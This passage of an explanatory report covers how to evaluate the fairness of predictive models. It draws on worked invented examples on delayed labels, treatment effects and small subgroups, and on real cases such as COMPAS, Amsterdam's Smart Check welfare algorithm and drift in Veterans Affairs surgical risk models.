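The invented tool predicts whether a patient will fall ill within six months. A patient who falls ill in the second month gets a positive label then, but a patient who stays well gets a negative label only after six months. An evaluator who counts every label available on a given day will therefore overestimate the proportion of patients who fall ill.

ProPublica made this mistake in its COMPAS data. It collected records up to April 2016 and wanted two years of follow-up, so it should have excluded everyone screened after April 2014. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had removed the later defendants who had not reoffended but kept 998 who had. This raised the apparent rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error did not affect false positive rates, which are calculated only from people who didn't reoffend, and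 it changed false negative rates little. It did change the share of higher-risk ratings that were correct, because that share depends on how many reoffenders are in the data. Many researchers had by then used the same files to test new fairness measures.

The clinic can fix this by setting one cut-off date for everyone and including only patients with the full six months of follow-up. Survival analysis can also include patients with shorter follow-up, by counting each patient for as long as they were observed. Until the labels arrive, the clinic can check statistical parity and the distribution of scores. If it changes the threshold in the meantime, it should keep the scores so that it can later calculate the error rates for the new threshold too.

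### Labels that only some people have

Waiting for outcomes doesn't help if some patients' outcomes are never known. Clinicians are likely to test patients flagged by the model more thoroughly than others. *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (2023) warns that models in use can change both which patients get a confirmed diagnosis and how doctors treat them.

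Suppose clinics diagnose every ill patient the invented tool flags, but only half of the 60 it misses in group A. Group A's records will then contain 240 flagged cases and 30 unflagged ones, so its true positive rate will appear to be 88.9% instead of 80%. If clinics diagnose all 40 missed patients in group B, the rate there will stay at 80%. The tool will seem to work better for group A only because 30 ill patients in that group have no diagnosis.

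Crime data have the same weakness. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some defendants recorded as not reoffending must therefore have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the comparison of error rates will be wrong, and nobody will be able to tell from the data.

As with old labels, a clinic can correct for this by testing a random sample of unflagged patients. If it tests one in ten, each case it finds represents about ten, so the estimate is imprecise. Group A has 655 unflagged patients, of whom 60 are ill, so a sample of 66 would contain about six cases. The estimate of missed patients could easily be off by 40 in either direction, which would put the true positive rate anywhere from about 71% to 92%. A larger sample narrows the range but requires many tests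 on people who are probably well.

If testing isn't possible, an evaluator can calculate a range of possible values for the measure, as is done for patients lost to follow-up. A fairness claim that fails under a modest assumption about undiagnosed illness isn't well supported. Predictive parity is less affected by missing labels than equalised odds is, because it needs labels only for flagged patients, whom clinicians have a reason to follow up.

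### Outcomes that the tool changes

A clinic buys the invented tool to prevent illness, and preventing illness also changes the labels. For example, the tool might be used on the same kinds of patients as in the test, and treatment might prevent half of the illness among those it flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, fell ill | 120 | 80 |
| Flagged, stayed well | 225 | 200 |
| Not flagged, fell ill | 60 | 40 |
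| Not flagged, stayed well | 595 | 680 |
| Observed false positive rate | 27.4% | 22.7% |
| Observed true positive rate | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Flags that seem right | 34.8% | 28.6% |

In group A, treatment prevented illness in 120 patients, who now count as false positives. The group's false positive rate is therefore (105 + 120)/(700 + 120), or 27.4%. Group B has 80 such patients, so its rate is (120 + 80)/(800 + 80), or 22.7%. The two rates were equal before and now differ by almost 5 points, although the model has not changed and treatment works equally well in both groups. They differ because group A had more illness to prevent, and so has more of these apparent errors.

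Unequal care can also make a tool appear to work better for the group it helps less. If treatment prevented half of the illness in group A but only a quarter in group B, the observed true positive rate would be 66.7% in group A and 75% in group B. A reader might conclude that the tool finds a larger share of cases in group B.

Sometimes the distortion makes the model look better. If a tool predicts that certain patients will do badly and doctors therefore withhold treatment, those patients may do badly because they weren't treated, and the prediction will look accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that evaluators should judge such models by their effects on decisions and patients' outcomes, not by accuracy alone.

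A clinic has several ways to deal with this, though none is free:

- It can run the tool silently before use, recording predictions that no clinician sees. The labels then show what happens without the tool, but only for that period.
- It can withhold a random share of flags. This allows a direct comparison, but is hard to defend if doctors already know that the treatment works.
- It can record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened otherwise. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that the records include every reason why some patients were treated and others weren't.

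In the invented case, an evaluator who knew that treatment halves illness could double the 120 and 80 observed cases to recover the original table. But the evaluator would need to know the effect in each group, because an average for all patients could hide the differences between groups that a fairness test should find.

Treatment doesn't affect statistical parity, because it doesn't change who received the flag. Statistical parity remains the easiest measure to follow after launch, but it can't show whether the flags are right.

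### How large a gap could chance hide?

In the test, the true positive rate was 80% in both groups, a measured gap of zero. The calculation used only the 300 and 200 patients who fell ill, so the standard error of the gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2/300 + 0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.037.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 7 percentage points either way. The tool could therefore find a noticeably larger share of cases in one group than in the other even if the measured gap is zero. The interval for the false positive rate is narrower, at 3.6 points either way, because more patients stayed well. The developers would need about 13 times as many ill patients, or about 12,800 patients in each group, to narrow the interval for the true positive rate to 2 points either way.

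If a supplier reports "no significant difference" from a test with few patients, the test may just have been too small to find one. To support a claim of near-equality, the whole interval must lie within the tolerance the team set beforehand. With a tolerance of 5 points, the claim would fail here even though the measured gap is zero.

The problem gets worse when the evaluator combines attributes. Suppose each group consists of two sexes and three age bands of equal size, with the same share of ill patients in each. Each subgroup then has 50 ill patients in group A and 33 in group B. The interval for the gap between matching subgroups widens to nearly 18 points either way. A tool could perform poorly for older women in group B even if the overall figures for sex, age and group all looked equal, and the test might not show it.

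Published evaluations also estimate rates more precisely for some groups than for others. *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* (2026) reports a true positive rate of 86.7% for White patients (interval 86.1% to 87.4%) and 67.8% for patients aged 18 to 44 (interval 57.1% to 81.6%). The rate is probably lower for the younger patients, but it is unclear from these intervals whether the gap is closer to 5 points or to 30.

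Researchers deal with small groups in different ways, and each limits what they can claim. *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models* (2026), on patients with Type 2 diabetes, excludes smaller ethnic groups (6% of the cohort) from its fairness comparison because their results might vary too much. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (2026) merges racial groups of fewer than 20 patients into "Others". Readers can easily notice when a group is left out, but a result for "Others" may not describe any of the groups it contains, since good performance for one can offset poor performance for another.

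When a team tests many subgroups, some will look bad by chance. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) describes a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The paper marks five subgroups for attention without adjusting for the number of comparisons. One was a group of 895 Black patients whose predicted and actual risks differed by 2.4 percentage points. If a tenth of them died, chance alone could account for a difference of about 2 percentage points, so the finding is a reason to check again with new patients. Adjusting for multiple comparisons would reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss real gaps in small groups. A team deciding whether to adjust should consider which mistake it could correct later.

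### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

Calculating any of the five measures requires data on who belongs to which group, even if the model doesn't use that data. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, kept race out of their model's inputs but used it to weight the training data and to test the results. A supplier that deletes race from its data can say that its model ignores race, but it can't check whether the model works equally well for all racial groups.

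Partly missing data are more common. In one of the two data sets in the lung cancer study, race was missing for 165 of 941 patients. Those patients may differ from the rest, for instance if one hospital didn't ask about race. An evaluator should at least report results for these patients separately.

When the attribute is missing altogether, analysts sometimes infer it from a name or a postcode, and the mistakes tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose a tool finds 80% of cases in one group and 60% in another of the same size, and the method of inference puts one ill patient in five into the wrong group. The measured rates will be

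0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76% and 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%.

The measured gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, and a larger sample won't correct this error. The calculation assumes that mistakes in classifying people are unrelated to the tool's predictions. If the tool uses postcodes, it may treat people differently based on the same information the analyst uses to classify them, and the measured gap could then be too large.

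*Exploring Bias and Prediction Metrics to Characterise the Fairness of Machine Learning* (2024) advises against relying on neighbourhood averages, such as local income, and calls on health authorities to share and link data about individuals. A cheaper option is to ask a random sample of patients to state their ethnicity. The analyst can then estimate how often the inferred groups are wrong and correct the measure, although this widens the measure's uncertainty interval.

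Even when a dataset records an attribute such as race, the record may not match how people would describe themselves. ProPublica, for example, used the sheriff's office's classification of defendants by race. Rountree and Lin (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found that only 6 of 24 medical papers with data on race or ethnicity stated that patients had reported it themselves.

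### Choosing a measure after seeing the results

When fairness measures conflict, a reader's verdict can depend heavily on which ones they see. For example, *Social determinants of healthy aging* (2026) reports no evidence of bias in the ratios of accuracy and of correct positive predictions between Black and White participants. Its table gives these ratios as 1.10 and 0.87, which supports the claim if one accepts them as close enough to equal. But the same table gives a true positive rate of 34% for Black participants and 81% for White participants.

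The table leaves out the false positive rate, but the other published figures imply that it is under 10% for Black participants and about 40% for White participants. The model therefore gives positive predictions far more readily to White participants. Its accuracy is still higher for Black participants because only about a quarter of them have the outcome, compared with half of the White participants, and a model that rarely predicts the outcome for them is usually right. A reader of that one sentence could be misled even if nobody picked the favourable ratios deliberately.

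Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An chose their main fairness measure in advance and said how they would interpret it. They used the gap in positive predictions between racial groups because their correction mainly targeted unequal representation in the data. On hospital records of patients with diabetes, the gap fell from 0.206 to 0.124, but their secondary measure, a ratio of error rates that equals 1 under equalised odds, worsened from 0.444 to 0.291. In a second data set, the gap in positive predictions grew from 0.693 to 0.730. They therefore reported a trade-off. If they had been free to choose a measure after seeing the results, they could have reported only the smaller gap in the hospital data.

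*KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing tool and tests it on simulated patients, chooses a fairness measure based on the harm that the most serious type of error would do. For predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, it prioritises equal rates of missed cases across groups, because a missed patient goes home without extra support. For predicting deaths in intensive care, it prioritises calibration in each group, because doctors consult the risk estimate repeatedly during a stay. In its simulations, the method that best improved calibration did not reliably equalise error rates, so the choice of measure affects how developers build the model as well as how they judge it.

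Publishing the four counts for each group, as in the first table above, would prevent much of the selective reporting. Readers could then calculate statistical parity, equalised odds, predictive parity and their intervals themselves. To check calibration, they would also need a table of the number of patients and cases at each level of risk.

### What published clinical models report

Most prominent papers report no such comparison. Rountree and Lin found that none of 45 widely cited articles on models that predict heart disease or severe COVID-19 evaluated a fairness metric. They had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better because the metrics were already well known when those papers appeared. Some of the 45 compared AUROC or calibration between groups but did not discuss what the differences meant for fairness. When Rountree and Lin later searched a medical database for papers that mentioned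 both fairness and risk prediction, they found five new models, none from their original sample, whose developers had made fairness metrics central to the evaluation.

Reviews that start from research on bias naturally find more use of fairness metrics. *Unmasking Bias in AI* (2023) covers 20 studies of models based on health records, 12 of which used fairness metrics. Nine of the 12 compared error rates, three compared shares of positive predictions and one examined calibration. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a preprint of *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in a larger collection of studies. Of the uses of group measures it counted, about two-thirds compared performance, such as accuracy or error rates, and 31% compared shares of predictions. Researchers assessed calibration only nine times,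 although doctors need to know whether a predicted risk of 30% means 30% for the patient in front of them.

Evaluators have many fairness metrics to choose from, but most require outcome labels, which aren't available for current patients until follow-up is complete. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), the final version of the review by Matos and colleagues, lists 63 metrics from 42 publications, one more of each than the preprint. In the preprint, Matos and colleagues classified 47 of 62 metrics as requiring outcome labels. Only 18 came from work on health care, and just one measured clinical utility, meaning whether acting on a model's predictions does more good than harm in each group.

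Uncertainty gets even less attention. Rountree and Lin observe that researchers who report fairness metrics commonly give a single figure without an interval. For a test the size of the invented one, such a report would give the gap in true positive rates as zero and omit the margin of 7 points either way.

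## Does a fair result in testing carry over to real use?

Amsterdam tested a fairness claim about one welfare algorithm before launch and again in real use, and got different results. The city gave journalists the algorithm's code and documents and ran the journalists' tests on its own records, so outsiders can examine the claim at each stage in unusual detail.

### Screening welfare applications

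When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and make home visits. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

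Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model calculated a risk score from 15 features and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The features included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features, such as postcodes, that could indirectly reveal ethnicity. It also chose a type of model whose predictions staff could trace back to the features.

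After feedback from an advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates, the city reduced the number of variables and removed age. But according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council advised stopping the project in March 2022 because it considered the use of personal data disproportionate to the few irregularities the algorithm would find. The city could truthfully claim that the council had changed the inputs, but not that it supported the tool.

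The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. So the model learned mostly from people someone had already found suspicious. The city also admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

### Choosing how to count wrong flags

To measure fairness, the city divided the number of people in each group whom the model flagged without good reason by the total number of people in that group. It wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly. It rejected whether flags were equally reliable across groups as the main measure because it considered this more relevant to the model's efficiency than to its effect on vulnerable groups.

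The city could calculate this measure from the outcomes of flagged applications and a count of all applicants, without investigating anyone the model had passed over. But even when the measure is equal for two groups, people who have done nothing wrong can be more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of all applicants in each group, and 47% of the first group and 60% of the second are worth investigating. The model then wrongly flags 19% of the blameless people in the first group and 25% of those in the second.

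For the original model, Lighthouse Reports gives these figures:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model flagged non-Dutch people more often and wrongly flagged a larger share of them, but a larger share of its flags on Dutch people were wrong. Dividing the city's measure by the false positive rate gives the share of each group not worth investigating. The remainder, about 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these figures, had the label "investigation-worthy". These applicants were therefore much more like the training cases than like an ordinary intake.

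### A trial without consequences

The city next ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, but their findings had no effect on the applicants. On the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

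The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers showed the reverse pattern, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. Overall, Lighthouse Reports found that the original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

The developers reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so the training data gave less support for treating features common among migrants as signs of an error.

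Afterwards the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model was still more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still discriminate against people with particular combinations of characteristics, such as women with a migration background.

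### Does narrowing one gap always widen another?

The reweighting also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports treats this as mathematically guaranteed and concludes that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another. That is too strong. The impossibility results described earlier rule out meeting all the definitions at once, but they don't prevent developers from narrowing several gaps together, as in this invented example, where an improved model makes half as many wrong flags in group B:

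| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worth investigating | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| Rightly flagged | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 200 | 100 |
| Share of the group flagged | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 23% | 40% | 25% |

All three gaps between the groups shrink, although the base rates still differ.

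Amsterdam faced a trade-off because non-Dutch people had the higher false positive rate, but flags on Dutch people were more often wrong. If the developers had removed only enough wrong flags from the non-Dutch group to lower its figure on the city's measure to 13.70%, and changed nothing else, about 28% of that group's remaining flags would have been wrong. The gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong would have grown from 6 points to almost 12, while the gap in the share of people flagged would have narrowed from about 18 points to 14. Whether improving one measure harms another depends on the starting figures and on which errors the developers remove.

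### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while Openresearch.amsterdam gives April as the start. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center.

The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. In its trial, the original model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. The city had almost closed the nationality gap by reweighting before deployment, so the deployed model went from near-equality to a gap in the other direction. The city hadn't corrected the gender gap.

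Lighthouse Reports also found that the pilot led to more investigations, and that these were hardly more likely than before to uncover a problem. By contrast, Openresearch.amsterdam reports that in the city's final evaluation the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, though the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on the number of unnecessary investigations, unless they compare different periods or count different things. They agree more closely on bias, as the pilot's manager told reporters that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The alderman responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023.

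Around the start of the pilot, the city had claimed in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now" on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, country of birth and nationality. "Now" meant the caseworkers' screening. The city gave no figures or test dates with this claim, but said it would assess the new method after the pilot.

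The entry now marks the algorithm as out of use but keeps the claim and doesn't mention the pilot's results, even though someone edited the page in September 2025. Given the 22% gap between women and men, the earlier test is no longer enough to support the claim. The gap doesn't disprove the claim, because the caseworkers might have had a larger one in the same months. A claim limited to "applications made in 2021 and 2022" would have remained accurate and shown readers that the evidence came from before launch.

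### Why the result changed

The applicants may have changed, since the pilot began more than a year after the trial period ended. People who applied in 2023 may have had different finances, housing or earlier benefits. The unusual training data are a less complete explanation. They could have made the model perform badly on ordinary applications, but it would also have performed badly on the recent applications in the trial.

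Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because the model flagged too many people. It argues that the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but that the new bias is harder to explain. However, the threshold can also affect bias. Blameless people in one group might have either very low or very high scores, while those in another group mostly score just below a high threshold. That threshold would then produce more wrong flags in the first group, and a lower one might produce more in the second. If the city kept the scores, it could recalculate the gaps between groups at other thresholds.

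Investigators may also have judged applications differently in the pilot. Their reviews in the trial had no consequences, but in the pilot they handled live cases and could ask applicants for more evidence. Women and Dutch nationals, the groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot, were also the groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. This may be because investigators cleared members of these groups more readily, which would make flags against them look wrong whether the model or a caseworker had raised them. To test this, several investigators could judge the same files without knowing the applicant's sex or nationality.

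Chance is also a serious possibility, since nearly 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing error rates. Suppose half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and 98 women (12.25%). The women's rate would be about 22% higher, but the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people of each sex, the interval would only just exclude zero. Neither the Pulitzer Center nor Lighthouse Reports gives an interval for the 22%, so the figure is reason to suspect a gap but doesn't establish one.

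The records make it hard to separate these explanations. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions were substantially the same. Data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, and received only totals. Those totals covered one characteristic at a time, so the journalists could not use them to answer de Zwart's question about migrant women.

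### A different population in use

A model's error rate for a group is an average over the people in it, so it can change when their circumstances do, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of blameless applicants with simple finances and 30% of those with complicated finances. In the test data, 20% of each group has complicated finances, so the false positive rate is 10% in both. At launch, the share with complicated finances is still 20% in the first group but 40% in the second, so the false positive rates are now 10% and 15%.

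Many such problems can be detected before launch. In this example, the city could count the simple and complicated applications from each group at the office where it planned to use the model, then recalculate the test results for that mix, without waiting for any outcomes. This works only if the model's error rate for each kind of applicant stays the same and the analyst knows which differences matter. In the pilot of the skin-diagnosis tool described earlier, the developers had compared ethnic groups, but skin tone was the difference that mattered.

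The result also depends on how common real errors are. The published figures for Amsterdam's original model imply that it flagged about 44% of the Dutch applicants worth investigating and 59% of the non-Dutch ones. Suppose these rates and the false positive rates had carried over exactly to a population in which only 7% of each group was worth investigating, about the share that caseworkers flagged.

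| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged share of the group, published | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged share of the group, at 7% | 24.0% | 40.8% |
| Share of flags that were wrong, published | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of flags that were wrong, at 7% | 88.6% | 90.8% |

On the city's measure, the gap would have grown from 4 points to almost 17. Flags would also have become slightly less reliable for non-Dutch people than for Dutch people, reversing the published order. A test on past investigations can therefore establish little about ordinary applicants, even if the error rates stay exactly the same. These figures don't explain the pilot, in which the city used a different version of the model and the gap was in the opposite direction.

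A test can also leave out part of the population. *Applied and Filtered* found no candidates aged 55 or over in about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency from 2017 to 2022, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Comparing the candidates in those records could not show how the system would treat older people if the agency began to include them.

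An organisation's own checks can make its data less representative. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, warns that selectively checking one group uncovers more violations in that group and creates a distorted picture of it. Suppose 5% of people in each of two groups of 1,000 have made an error, and an organisation checks 400 people at random in the first group and 100 in the second. It will find about 20 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. If it treats everyone it didn't check as blameless, errors will appear four times as common in the first group.

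### The same score, different decisions

Even if an algorithm flags equal shares of each group, staff may not treat those flags equally. Smart Check left staff two opportunities to depart from its advice. An enforcement employee could decide that a flagged application wasn't worth investigating, and a caseworker could send an unflagged one to enforcement anyway. In an invented example, this is enough to turn equal flags into unequal investigations:

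| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flags that staff dismiss | 30 | 10 |
| Unflagged applications that staff add | 10 | 30 |
| Investigated | 80 (8%) | 120 (12%) |

A claim that the algorithm satisfies statistical parity would be true here, but people in group B would be 50% more likely to face an investigation. Staff discretion can also reduce a gap, for example if staff notice that the algorithm often misreads one kind of document and dismiss the flags that result. Amsterdam used training and written instructions to discourage its staff from trusting the algorithm too much. Those measures support a claim about process, but only records of what staff did could show whether they treated similar flags alike.

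The audit of Barcelona's employment agency shows why totals for the entire process aren't enough. An analyst there turns an employer's requirements into search terms, searches a commercial platform and decides which candidates to shortlist. Despite overall parity between men and women, for mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at only 79% of men's rate, just below the 80% that American employment guidelines use as a warning sign. Non-binary candidates reached it at less than a third of men's rate, although there were only 285 of them.

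The gap could have come from the platform, the analysts, the employers' requirements or differences between the candidates, so these figures don't prove that analysts favoured men over equally suitable women. The agency didn't record which profiles the platform left out of its search results, or why analysts chose the candidates they did. The data also contained nothing about candidates' skills or work experience, and almost a quarter of the records didn't include gender. The supplier kept its ranking method secret from the agency.

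To isolate the effect of staff discretion, an organisation needs to record each person's score, group and final treatment, and whether staff saw the score before deciding. An analyst can then compare people with similar scores. If staff investigate 60% of people who score between 0.56 and 0.60 in one group, but 40% of those with the same scores in another, the organisation has reason to look more closely. The comparison alone doesn't prove discrimination, because staff may have seen something relevant that the model didn't, such as a missing bank statement. Hiding the score from staff in a random selection of cases would show how much seeing it changes their decisions for each group.

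### Silent trials, pilots and comparison groups

Amsterdam's first trial came close to a silent trial, in which nobody acts on the model's output, but investigators reviewed only the applications the model flagged. A better trial would also give them a random sample of unflagged applications, to estimate how many cases the model missed. Investigators would not be told which applications were flagged, so the model's output could not influence them.

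| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | How the model performs on current cases, before anyone acts on its output | How staff and applicants respond to it |
| Pilot without a comparison group | How often each group faces a wrong investigation in real use | Whether the old process would have treated the groups more or less equally |
| Randomised comparison | Whether the tool, as staff use it, changes the gap between groups | Whether the result holds elsewhere or later |

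Amsterdam's pilot had no comparison group. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare them. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model. Both accounts may be right, because according to the register entry, an employee checked each application after the algorithm had labelled it. An employee who already knows the label can catch some of the algorithm's mistakes, but their decisions don't show what a caseworker would have decided without it. Comparing the pilot with earlier years would be a weak substitute, because the applicants might have changed.

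The city could instead have assigned each application at random to the algorithm or a caseworker. This would not have deprived anyone of help, since the city screened every applicant anyway. It could then have compared the gap between women and men under the two methods. Random assignment makes the applicants assigned to each method similar on average, so a difference between the gaps too large to be chance would be due to the method.

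Such a comparison needs many cases because it involves four groups of people. If the 1,600 applications were divided equally between the two methods and between women and men, and about 10% of each group were wrongly flagged, the 95% interval for the difference between the two gaps would be about 6 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take roughly 13,800 applications. The pilot's manager wanted another 12 months. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in about 3,800 applications if the pilot lasted five months, or about 6,400 if it lasted three. That would have been enough to detect a difference of 3 or 4 points, but not a smaller one.

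The city could also have had a caseworker and the algorithm screen every application independently, then investigated everyone either one flagged. This would have given a more precise comparison, because both methods would have judged the same people. But the city would have had to investigate more people than under either method alone, which is hard to justify when unnecessary investigations are the harm it was trying to reduce.

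Such a trial would not have settled every objection. De Zwart argued that the city should not use people's past data to judge their future behaviour at all, and the advisory council considered the project disproportionate however well it worked. But the city would have learned more about the alternative from a comparison. After stopping the pilot, it returned to screening by caseworkers, who, according to its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The algorithm had also wrongly flagged those groups more often in the pilot. Without figures for both methods from the same months, the city could not tell which treated them worse.

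## How long does a fairness result remain valid?

Amsterdam's pilot lasted a few months, but hospitals and public bodies keep many systems in use for years. In that time the gap between two groups can change even if nobody alters the model, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Researchers call this fairness drift.

### Ten years of operations on veterans

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed three models that predict whether a patient will die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Their data covered 1,739,666 operations at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained the models on operations from 2013, without using race as an input, and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

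For each measure, the gap was the women's figure minus the men's, or the Black patients' figure minus the White patients'. The measures included accuracy, the true positive rate and calibration error, which is the average distance between the predicted risks and the rates at which patients had the complication.

They also ran a second version of each model and updated it when its predictions drifted. A program compared predictions with outcomes as they arrived and tracked the calibration error for all patients together. If the error rose, the program raised an alert and selected the recent records that reflected the new pattern. A statistical procedure that favoured small changes then chose a correction, or none. The corrections changed how scores translated into risks without retraining the model. The model for deaths received two corrections in ten years, the pneumonia model four and the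 readmissions model six.

In the 2013 test, accuracy was 9 to 12.5 percentage points higher for women than for men in all three models. But the true positive rate was 13.8 points lower for women in the readmission model and 17.9 points lower in the pneumonia model. Women had fewer complications, and the models flagged fewer healthy women than healthy men, which raises accuracy when most patients stay well. So where the table shows a wider accuracy gap between the sexes, the gap widened in women's favor.

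| Model and measure | Gap in the original model | Effect of updating |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, accuracy by race | Stable | None |
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned close to its starting size |
| Death, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | No detectable effect |
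| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and so ended up larger than in the original model |

The original pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both races, but faster for Black patients. It had started 1.3 points higher for them, so the faster fall would first have closed the gap and then reversed it.

The updates were poorly suited to closing gaps between men and women. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so the alerts and corrections mostly reflected men's outcomes. Each correction also applied equally to everyone with the same score, so it could not fix an error in women's scores without changing men's.

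Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%. The results are good evidence that gaps change over time, but weaker evidence about any single row of the table.

### Fairer on one measure, less fair on another

In the original pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed while the accuracy gap widened. In this invented example, both happen because the model's predictions for men become too high by another half a percentage point, while nothing changes for women.

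| | Men, first year | Men, later year | Women, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Developed pneumonia | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Average predicted risk | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Calibration error (points) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 190 | 230 | 105 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 76% | 89% |

The calibration gap shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.1 because the predictions for men are now almost as far off as those for women, which have not improved. The accuracy gap grows from 9 points to 13 because the higher scores push 40 more healthy men over the threshold.

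Something similar happened in the real model, where calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women. Updating the model then improved calibration more for men, so the gap became larger than in the original model even though the predictions were better. Reports should therefore give each group's figures alongside the gap, so that readers can tell whether a gap narrowed because one group improved or the other got worse.

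### What an update can change

Davis and colleagues corrected scores, but many organisations retrain the entire model. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared ways of retraining in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, using data on 496 people under 20 with Type 1 diabetes. Their models predicted which weeks would include more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided each of four data sets into six periods, then either left the first model unchanged or retrained it on all earlier data, a random sample of those data, or only the latest period.

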